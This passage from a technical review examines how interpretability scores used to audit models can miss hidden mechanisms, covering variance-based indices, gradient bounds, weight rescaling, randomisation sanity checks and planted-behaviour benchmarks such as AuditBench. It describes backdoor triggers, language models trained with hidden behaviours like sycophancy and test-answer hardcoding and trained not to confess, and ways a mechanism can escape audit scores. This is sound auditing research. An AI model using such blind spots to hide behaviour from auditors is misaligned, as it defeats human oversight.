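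Lowering the cut-off would catch this trigger, but it would also catch many harmless features. Let $x$ be uniform between $-1$ and 1. One model adds 100 to the output when $x$ falls in a tiny interval with probability one in a million. Another adds 0.1 when $x$ is positive and subtracts 0.1 when it is negative. Both effects have a variance of about 0.01, and a slight adjustment to the 0.1 makes the two indices exactly equal. No cut-off can then separate the rare, severe effect from the slight one that is always present, so this pair is a blind spot of the total index for an auditor who cares about severity.

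The trigger is even harder to detect when the index is estimated from a sample, because a sample of 100,000 inputs will probably not contain the trigger, and its estimated contribution is then zero. If the sample does contain it, recording the largest change as well as the average squared change would expose it. An auditor could also change the audit distribution. If half of the inputs contained the trigger, it would add 2,500 to the variance and its index would be above 99.9%, but the auditor would need some idea of what the trigger looks like to set this up.

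### Equal roles, unequal shares of activation variance

Inside a network, researchers often summarise a layer by its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and treat the remaining directions as minor. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran a controlled test of this practice in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to compute several features of an input, each through a separate output, so that every feature had the same role.

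In the basic experiment, a network was trained to output two features of an input made up of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one number, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd (a four-way XOR). The remaining numbers were noise. By the end of training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from each feature's value, and recorded the share of the activation variance that the feature explained.

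*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one, so the gap was not simply due to a head start.

Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a non-linear feature in many ways. It may store intermediate results, such as particular patterns of the four inputs, that a regression on the final answer does not capture. The gap disappeared only when the researchers both trained on the hard feature first and counted the variance explained by all such patterns. An auditor of an existing model can do neither, because the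 first requires retraining the model and the second requires knowing in advance which inputs the hidden feature uses.

Rarity has a similar effect. The researchers trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rarer features explained less variance. The researchers suggest that frequent features develop earlier because they receive more training updates. Some of the difference also follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activations by the same amount whenever it is present, its variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its frequency. This factor is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones.

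A feature with a small share could still have a large effect on the output. The researchers added or subtracted multiples of the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature. This shift flipped the network's answer about that feature on every input and left the other answer unchanged, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the other feature did.

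The reason is easy to see in a layer with two units, $h_1=a\,s_1$ and $h_2=b\,s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent signals with variance 1. Let the network's two outputs be $h_1/a$ and $h_2/b$. They equal $s_1$ and $s_2$ whatever $a$ and $b$ are, but the share of the layer's variance that belongs to $s_2$ is

$$\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

which can be any number between 0 and 1. A tenfold difference in variance, like the one in the experiment, needs only a threefold difference in scale, and larger weights in the next layer make up for it. The share can also be large for a signal with no effect. If the next layer gives $h_2$ a weight of zero, the variance of $h_2$ stays the same. An activation share is therefore a score computed from activations alone, with the blind spots of that family.

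These shares affect several common tools. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network in the basic experiment was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because they are trained to reconstruct activations with a small squared error, which favours high-variance features. An auditor may then have no separate learned direction to score for a low-variance feature.

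Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. Networks trained on both features had activations very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy one. An auditor who compared the activations of a suspect model and a trusted reference could therefore miss a hard feature added to the suspect model.

The bias has exceptions. Image classifiers with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, gave the most variance to shape, although shape was the hardest feature to learn. In some simple networks, combining the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. All the networks were small and the data synthetic, so the figures of 50% and 5% are a poor guide to the size of the gap in a large language model. The scaling argument holds for networks of any size, whichever features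 the bias favours.

### Why neither ignoring variance nor intervening is enough

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) argue from these results that variance is a poor proxy for importance, and that analyses relying on it will tend to find the simplest part of what a system does. Their extreme example of this separation is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted, so a system can carry out an orderly computation even though none of its internal states is in a readable format. The example shows that such a system is possible, but it isn't a prediction, since this kind of computation is generally too slow for practical use.

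They do not recommend ignoring variance. Much of the variation inside a network is noise, and in their basic experiment all but two dimensions of the last layer had no effect on the outputs. A method that weighted every direction equally would therefore hide the hard feature among irrelevant directions. The high-variance features also affected behaviour, so a high share of the variance was a useful lead.

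Interventions solve only part of the problem, because researchers usually choose which features to test using the same biased tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another, making the first look like the only mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues advise starting from the behaviour and checking whether the known features account for all of it. This would work in the basic experiment, because intervening on the easy feature leaves the hard output unexplained, but it is much harder when nobody has listed the model's behaviours.

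### Auditing with shares of activation variance

The 2026 paper *ICON decomposition* proposes ICON, an audit method based on activation variance, for finding shortcuts such as a scanner setting or a patient's sex. The auditor supplies inputs labelled with a list of concepts and the correct outcome, and ICON then works through the layers one at a time.

1. It finds a direction in the layer's activations and a weighted combination of the concepts and the outcome that have the largest possible covariance with each other.
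2. It subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. It divides the variance that each pair explains among the concepts, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Each later concept receives only what the earlier ones left over.
4. It reports the variance that none of the concepts or the outcome explains.

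Giving shared variance to the strongest concept keeps false positives low. In one test, the researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artificial microscope-lens artefact, then audited it on image sets in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the artefact a share of less than 1% in the last two layers, even at a correlation of 0.94, while the score from linear probes rose to as much as 12%. In classifiers that had learned the artefact as a shortcut, its share at the output rose to 43% as the researchers made it more common in the training images of melanoma.

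The same rule can produce false negatives. Suppose a layer consists of one activation $h=c_1+c_2$, where the two concepts each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The model uses them equally, but the concept that comes first receives $(1+0.9)/2=95\%$ of the variance and the other receives 5%. A tiny difference in their weights decides which comes first. The rule can also assign variance to the outcome, so the outcome can receive the share of a shortcut that is closely correlated with it. The paper acknowledges that data cannot determine how to divide shared variance and presents its rule as a convention suited to screening.

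ICON also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. In the earlier example, an activation equal to $x_1x_2$ has no linear relation to either input, so both inputs would score zero and the variance would appear in the unexplained part. First-order indices have the same blind spot. The auditor can tell from the unexplained part that something is missing, but not whether the cause is a non-linear encoding or a concept that is not on the list.

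In simulated data with known answers, ICON had an error of 0.22 in the second-to-last layer, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement). The known answers were shares of activation variance, which the researchers obtained by intervening on the process that generated the images. The test therefore shows that ICON estimates these shares well, but not whether they match each concept's effect on the output. This problem is smallest at the output itself, where activation variance is output variance. In the skin-cancer experiment, early layers encoded the microscope artefact in both the clean and the affected classifier, and only the later layers distinguished the two.

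Two brain-scan models show how ICON works when the correct attribution is unknown. One model detected binge drinking with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, and retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced the accuracy to 53.3%. The other model predicted a person's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to true age and less than 1% to each other concept, leaving about 22% unexplained.

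Some of those tiny shares reflected real dependencies. A separate statistical test found that the age prediction depended on the date of the scan (a 0.4% share), reaction time (0.1%) and how often the person drank alcohol (0.1%), even after accounting for true age and the other concepts tested. Two other concepts, also at 0.1%, did not pass the test, so shares this small could not show on their own which dependencies were real. A 5% cut-off would have removed all five concepts from the list.

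### From squared gradients to the total index

Estimating a total Sobol index takes many runs of the model, because every input to be tested needs its own set of replacements. Gradients take far less work, because the cost of a backward pass does not grow with the number of inputs, as Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2023), in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions*, point out. The simplest gradient score for a whole distribution is the mean squared slope,

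$$\nu_i=\mathbb E\left[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X)\Big)^2\right].$$

A theorem connects this score to the total index. It rests on the Poincaré inequality, which says that a function with small slopes cannot vary much. A distribution satisfies the inequality if there is a finite number $C$ such that, for every function $g$ with a suitable derivative,

$$\mathrm{Var}\,g(X_i)\le C\;\mathbb E\big[g'(X_i)^2\big].$$

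The smallest such number is the distribution's Poincaré constant, $C_i$. It is at least the variance of $X_i$, because $g(x)=x$ has slope 1 everywhere.

The proof of the bound has three steps. *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) sets them out in a more general form.

1. Fix all inputs except $x_i$ at $x_{-i}$, and let $g(x_i)=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}]$. This is the sum of all parts of the decomposition that involve $x_i$. Its average over $x_i$ is zero, because the inputs are independent. Its slope is $\partial f/\partial x_i$, because the subtracted average does not depend on $x_i$.
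2. Apply the Poincaré inequality to $g$. For these fixed values, the average of $g^2$ is at most $C_i$ times the average of $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$.
3. Average both sides over $x_{-i}$. The left side becomes the variance in the numerator of the total index, and the right side becomes $C_i\nu_i$.

Dividing by the variance of the output gives

$$S_i^T\;\le\;\frac{C_i\,\nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

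For $f=x_1+x_2$ with two independent standard normal inputs, the bound is exact. Each slope is 1, the Poincaré constant is 1 and the output has variance 2, so the bound is $\tfrac12$. The total index is also $\tfrac12$, since each input contributes half of the variance. If the inputs are instead uniform between 0 and 1, the bound is $6/\pi^2\approx0.61$, but the total index is still $\tfrac12$.

The table compares the constant with the variance for several distributions. The last two rows have no finite constant.

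| Distribution of the input | Variance | Poincaré constant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $(0,1)$ | 0.083 | $1/\pi^2\approx0.101$ |
| Triangular on $(-1,1)$ | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 1 |
| Double exponential, density $\tfrac12e^{-\lvert x\rvert}$ | 2 | 4 |
| Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | none |
| Uniform on $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$ together | 1.083 | none |

Under the theorem's conditions, a small mean squared slope proves that the input accounts for little of the output's variance. A zero slope at a single point does not prove this. For example, take the saturated function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with $x$ uniform between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 on half of the interval and 0 on the other half, so the bound on the variance is $\tfrac12\cdot4/\pi^2\approx0.20$, which is above the true variance of 0.10.

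In the other direction, a large bound proves very little. Let $f=x_1+0.1\sin(100x_2)$ with standard normal inputs. The second term contributes about 0.5% of the variance, but its slopes are steep, and the bound on its total index is about 50. Since no index can exceed 1, this is a false alarm. Lüthen and colleagues show how to obtain lower bounds from derivatives as well, by expanding the function in a set of basis functions suited to the distribution. For standard normal inputs, the simplest case is

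$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E[\partial f/\partial x_i]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\;\le\;S_i^T\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E\big[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

For $x_1x_2$ the slopes average zero and their squares average 1, so the limits are 0 and 1. The true value is 1.

The theorem also concerns the true mean squared slope, which a sample can underestimate by missing the steep part. Let $x$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $f$ rise from 0 to 1 within an interval of width one millionth and be constant elsewhere. The true mean squared slope is a million, so the bound does not rule out a large effect of $x$. But a sample of 100,000 inputs will probably miss the interval, and every sampled slope will then be zero.

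### When the data leave a gap

The bound fails when the inputs fall into separate groups. Roustant and colleagues give an example in which $x$ is uniform on two intervals, $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$. The function $f$ is 0 on the lower interval, 1 on the upper one, and rises smoothly between them. The output has variance $\tfrac14$, and $x$ explains all of it, so the total index of $x$ is 1. But the slope is zero at every input that can occur, so the bound would be zero for any finite $C$. Therefore no Poincaré constant exists for this distribution.

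The mean squared slope therefore has a blind spot here. If we add a second, independent input, the models $f(x_1)+x_2$ and $x_2$ alone both have zero slope with respect to $x_1$ throughout the data, and more data will not change that. Knowing that $f$ is smooth does not help either, because it can rise gently across the whole gap.

A criterion due to Muckenhoupt shows what goes wrong. With $\rho$ for the density and $m$ for the median, a Poincaré constant exists if and only if

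$$\sup_{x>m}\;P(X>x)\int_m^x\frac{dt}{\rho(t)}$$

and its mirror image below the median are both finite. The integral of $1/\rho$ measures how hard it is to get from the median to $x$ through places where data occur. In a gap the density is zero and the integral is infinite.

If a few stray inputs fall in the gap, the theorem applies again, but its bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose these inputs occur with probability $\varepsilon$, spread evenly over the gap, and $f$ rises linearly there. The variance is still about $\tfrac14$ and the mean squared slope is $\varepsilon$, so the constant must be at least about $1/(4\varepsilon)$, which is 250,000 when one input in a million is stray. To prove that a total index is below 5%, the auditor must then show that the mean squared slope is less than about one five-millionth of the output's variance, and a sample of ordinary size cannot establish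 that.

Activations inside networks often behave like this. A feature may be off on most inputs and clearly on for the rest, with few values in between. An autoencoder that keeps only its $k$ largest activations makes such a gap more likely by setting many of the weaker ones to zero. If a later layer's response changes only within the gap, its slope is zero both when the feature is off and when it is on. Attribution patching then estimates no effect in either direction, while activation patching from an off input to an on input finds the full effect. An ordinary ReLU unit whose activations run continuously down to zero has no such gap.

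The auditor can repair the bound by treating the two groups separately. Let $q$ be the probability that the feature is on, and let $m_{\text{on}}$ and $m_{\text{off}}$ be the average outputs in the two states with everything else fixed. The variance due to the feature is

$$\text{variance within the two states}\;+\;q(1-q)\,(m_{\text{on}}-m_{\text{off}})^2 .$$

Gradients can bound the variance within each state if the values in that state have no gap between them. The last term requires running the model with the feature switched from one state to the other. In the example, the slopes contribute nothing and the switch contributes exactly $\tfrac14$. If a feature has only two values, the variance within each state is zero, so the patching effects determine the index without gradients. This repair still assumes that the feature is independent of the other variables. It also needs examples of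 both states, so it can't be used on a unit that stays inactive throughout the audit.

### Heavy tails and dependent inputs

Heavy-tailed distributions, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, also lack a Poincaré constant. Student's $t$ distribution in the table is an example. Heredia and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to slopes at extreme values. They replace the mean squared slope with

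$$\nu_{i,w}=\mathbb E\left[w(X_i)\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X)\Big)^2\right]$$

and use the constant that belongs to the weighted inequality. The weight can come from any suitable increasing function $g$ whose average is zero:

$$w(x)=-\frac{1}{g'(x)\,\rho(x)}\int_{-\infty}^{x}g(y)\,\rho(y)\,dy .$$

With this weight the constant is 1, and the inequality becomes an equality for $g$ itself. Choosing $g(x)=x$ for the $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives $w(x)=(3+x^2)/2$. For the sum of two such inputs, the weighted mean squared slope is 3 and the output's variance is 6, so the bound is again exactly $\tfrac12$.

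Weights can also tighten the bound for ordinary distributions. The bound is exact whenever the model has the form $u(x_{-i})+g(x_i)\,v(x_{-i})$, so Heredia and colleagues suggest estimating the input's main effect from data and using it as $g$. This requires the main effect to steadily rise or fall. In an XOR-type model the main effect is zero, so it can't be used to construct a weight.

Weighting the squared slopes does not fix the gap, because if every observed slope is zero, multiplying their squares by a finite weight still gives zero. The method therefore assumes a positive density on a single interval.

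*On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) covers dependent inputs. Inputs may depend on each other within a block, as long as the blocks are independent. Each block has one total index and one bound, which is based on the model's gradients with respect to all the inputs in the block. The method was tested on a model of river flooding with eight inputs in five blocks, one of which pairs the river's flow rate with the friction of its bed. The weighted bounds were tighter than the unweighted ones for every block and both outputs. They were also close to the true indices, except for the effect of the dyke's height on the yearly cost.

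Each bound used 80 sampled inputs, while the reference values for the indices used 40,000. This ratio overstates how many more inputs an ordinary estimate of the index would need than the bound, because the larger sample was chosen to make the reference values accurate.

Working with blocks has limitations for a neural network. A bound for a block does not show which of its members matters. The theory still does not cover exact copies, because two identical inputs always lie on a line and have no density in the plane. And if every component of a layer depends on every other, the only independent block is the whole layer, whose total index is 1 whatever the individual components do.

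## Testing a score before the audit

The earlier sections described blind spots proved for particular scores. An auditor who wants to use a new score, or a variant of an old one, can look for its blind spots before the audit, first on paper and then on models whose contents they already know.

### Finding a change that the score misses

Working on paper, the auditor lists every quantity the score depends on, such as the activations or slopes on the audit inputs, then looks for a change to the model that keeps them all fixed but alters the mechanism. If there is one, the original and altered models get the same score and form a blind spot. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe such changes as invariances of a method and advise rejecting any method with an invariance that conflicts with the task.

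If a score ranks neurons by their average activation, it is easy to find a change to the network that alters a neuron's effect on the output but not its score, because the score does not depend on the neuron's outgoing weights. In the network $f(x)=3\max(0,\,x_1-2x_2)$, replacing the 3 with 0 removes the neuron's entire effect on the output but leaves its average activation the same.

The reverse search, for a change that alters the score but keeps the function the same, is also useful. The two-unit layer in the previous section allowed such a change, and so do ReLU neurons, because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for every positive $c$. If a neuron has incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $v$, then

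$$v\,\max(0,\;w^\top x+b)=\frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\;c\,w^\top x+c\,b).$$

Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $c$ therefore multiplies the activation by $c$ and leaves every output unchanged. With $c=\tfrac1{100}$, the small network becomes $300\max(0,\,0.01x_1-0.02x_2)$. The table compares the two versions at the input $(4,1)$.

| Quantity | Original | Rescaled |
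|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Activation | 2 | 0.02 |
| Slope of the output in the activation | 3 | 300 |
| Slope times activation | 6 | 6 |
| Change in output from zero ablation | $-6$ | $-6$ |
| Change in output from adding 1 to the activation | $+3$ | $+300$ |

Each neuron in a layer can have its own scaling factor $c$. These factors can be chosen to rank the neurons that ever fire in any order of activation size without changing any output. A neuron that determines the whole output can therefore fall below any positive cut-off. The plain slope errs in the opposite direction, because it grows as the neuron's activation shrinks. If the activation becomes a hundred times smaller, a fixed steering push has a hundred times its former effect. Rescaling does not change correlation with the output, activation patching, attribution patching or Zhang and Wang's reliability score.

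Multiplying the activation by the size of the outgoing weights fixes this fault, since $2\times3=0.02\times300$. The product measures how much the neuron writes into the next layer, but not what later layers do with it.

In practice, training restricts these scales. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours balanced incoming and outgoing weights. In the example, this sum is $5c^2+9/c^2$, which is 14 for the original network and about 90,000 for the rescaled one. Activation size can therefore carry some information about importance in an ordinary network, but anyone who edits the weights after training can remove that information.

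The identity is exact only for ReLU and closely related functions, not for smooth functions such as GELU. But transformers can be rescaled in similar ways. An attention head's output is linear in its value vectors, so scaling them up and the head's output weights down by the same factor leaves the model's output unchanged. The gated neurons in many current language models multiply two quantities, one of which is linear in the layer's input and can be rescaled in the same way.

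A script can easily automate this check by rescaling every neuron by a random factor, confirming that the outputs agree, and recomputing the scores. Searching for invariances on paper depends more on ingenuity, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Even a successful search doesn't show how often trained models differ in that way.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A cruder test is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the score changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests for heat maps in 2018. In one, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true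 labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random. This fits the results on heat maps that ignore the later layers. The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rankings by absolute value stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the scores even when the gradients are meaningless.

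*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a failed test can be weak evidence about the method. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, each picture combined an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

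That result does not show that Guided Backpropagation is suitable for audits. Training can change both early and late layers, so a map that reflects only the early layers can pass the test if training has made those layers unresponsive to baboons. An auditor worried about a mechanism in the final layers should randomise only those layers.

A pass is also weak evidence. The usual test measures the visual similarity of two maps with the SSIM index and counts low similarity as success. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps whose covariance is not negative, uncorrelated ones minimise the expected index. Random noise therefore scores extremely well, and noisy gradients get an advantage over smoother methods. Requiring the score to be reproducible would not solve this. A score that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and the input would give the same answer every time on the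 same model and a completely different one after randomisation, but would contain no information about importance.

The randomised network may also behave much like the original. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has residual connections, and found that the class scores before and after were often clearly correlated. In such cases, a faithful map should change only a little. Auditors should measure how much the outputs changed before judging how much the map should have changed.

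### Random baselines in language models

The same tests apply to sparse autoencoders, since many audits of language models score their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

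A random network still gives each word a consistent internal pattern, so an autoencoder can find features that fire on one particular word, which are easy to describe. When each occurrence of a word received a new random input, accuracy fell to near chance. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

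Other measures separate trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, found higher scores for a trained Pythia-1B than for its random counterpart on most supervised measures. One measure, which checks whether removing features disrupts a single classifier without affecting others, was higher for the random network. The classifiers started from much lower accuracy on that network, so the comparison may mean little.

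In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed its directions, or the patterns that activate them, at random values and trained the rest. These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on ease of description (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). One baseline was only partly random, because its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could still determine up to 36% of their squared length.

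*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar artefact in a random BERT model, whose activations appeared to encode the sentiment of 300 film reviews. It recommends testing each finding against a distribution of results from randomised networks. Researchers can randomise the whole network, a single block, or only the orientation of a representation, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

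These baselines show whether a score comes out high when there is no mechanism to find, which is of limited use to an auditor who hopes to report that a mechanism is absent. That auditor needs to know how often the score comes out low when a mechanism is present, which requires testing it on models that contain a known mechanism.

### Planted mechanisms in image classifiers

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 24 deliberately abnormal classifiers with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seeds. They computed five kinds of visualisation on 50 ordinary test images. A method counted as detecting an abnormal model if its visualisations of that model were further from those of the normal models than its visualisations of any normal model were.

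All five methods detected the models trained on noisy or heavily stylised images, and most of those trained to resist adversarial changes. Many of these models had noticeably lower accuracy, so an auditor would have had little need for a heat map. The results below give the number of models detected for subtler changes.

| Method | Backdoor (6 models) | Label number printed in the corner (4) | Training on blurred faces (1) | One class missing from training (3) |
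|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures (images that exaggerate what a layer responds to) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even a normal thirteenth model would score higher than all the other twelve about once in thirteen tries, so a single detection is weak evidence. The ranking of methods also reverses between the first two columns, so a method's detection rate for one kind of mechanism is a poor guide to its rate for another.

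A further test checked whether the methods could identify the images on which a model behaved abnormally. For backdoors, the four attribution methods ranked an image with the trigger above an ordinary one 94 to 100% of the time. So heat maps can be very good for recognising a trigger once someone has supplied it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) focused on this distinction in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers of X-rays and dog breeds to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Before testing any explanation, they checked that the models did rely on these signals. A model passed only if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other inputs into the associated class. For a normal model, the figure had to stay below 10%.

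When the researchers supplied images with the signal, attribution maps highlighted the tag and the stripes but did worse on the blur. Some maps also highlighted the signal in models that did not use it. To simulate an auditor who does not know what to look for, they compared models that used the signal with models that did not, on images without the signal. None of the methods reliably distinguished them.

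They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for deployment. None of the explanations helped participants who had not heard about possible spurious signals. Among those who had, only a method that scores user-defined concepts helped, and only for visible signals.

### Planted behaviours in language models

The largest recent test of this kind uses language models with hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

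| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, likewise | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, likewise | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

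The three best tools used only the model's text. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training against confession.

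Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. The tool listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, so, like every activation score, it could not detect behaviours that its prompts did not trigger. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the activation tools helped the agent find it. Making the model write the user's messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the more easily audited models, because the invented users mentioned working at Anthropic.

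The autoencoder sometimes helped. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16. In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not use it. For a model that cheated by hardcoding test answers, the listed features concerned the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions. These success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together. An auditor evaluating the score alone should also record whether the relevant feature was on the list.

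It also matters whether the model actually learned the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in the other six, counting those as misses would make it look worse than it is.

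Researchers can also plant features in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, so a rare trigger would probably have had no feature of its own to score.

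### Planted mechanisms may be easier to find

A detection rate on planted mechanisms predicts the rate in an audit only if natural mechanisms are about as hard to find. Researchers usually plant a mechanism by briefly training an existing model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces that ordinary training does not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference in activations indicated the training topic. Adding this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. An agent with this information identified specific details of the training more than 30 times as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

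*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varied the planting method while keeping the strength of the behaviour roughly equal. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tested them with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from the outputs of those models. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the original training on human preferences, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise.

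Diluting the training data is not a dependable remedy. The 2025 study found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces, but when Szablewski and colleagues mixed training data and unrelated text in equal amounts, the oracles' accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. They recommend testing every tool on models from several planting methods. An auditor is safest quoting the lowest of the resulting detection rates.

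Behaviours that nobody planted are harder to use as tests because their causes are unknown. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for those causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the names were part of the cause.

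The researchers collected many such edits and asked an AI agent to predict which ones changed a behaviour. The agent did no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or written descriptions of activations than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the written descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

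Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it adds a concept to the activations that is not in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt. The comparison with AuditBench is inexact because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour. The study also left out patching and steering because they come too close to running the experiment, so its result is evidence against reading activations but not against interventions.

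### Benchmarks with blind spots

Some benchmarks remove the features that a score ranks highest and measure the effect, so they don't need to plant anything. ROAR (RemOve-And-Retrain), a widely used benchmark for heat maps, deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Heat maps rank higher when this accuracy is lower. Retraining prevents the classifier from failing merely because the damaged images look unfamiliar.

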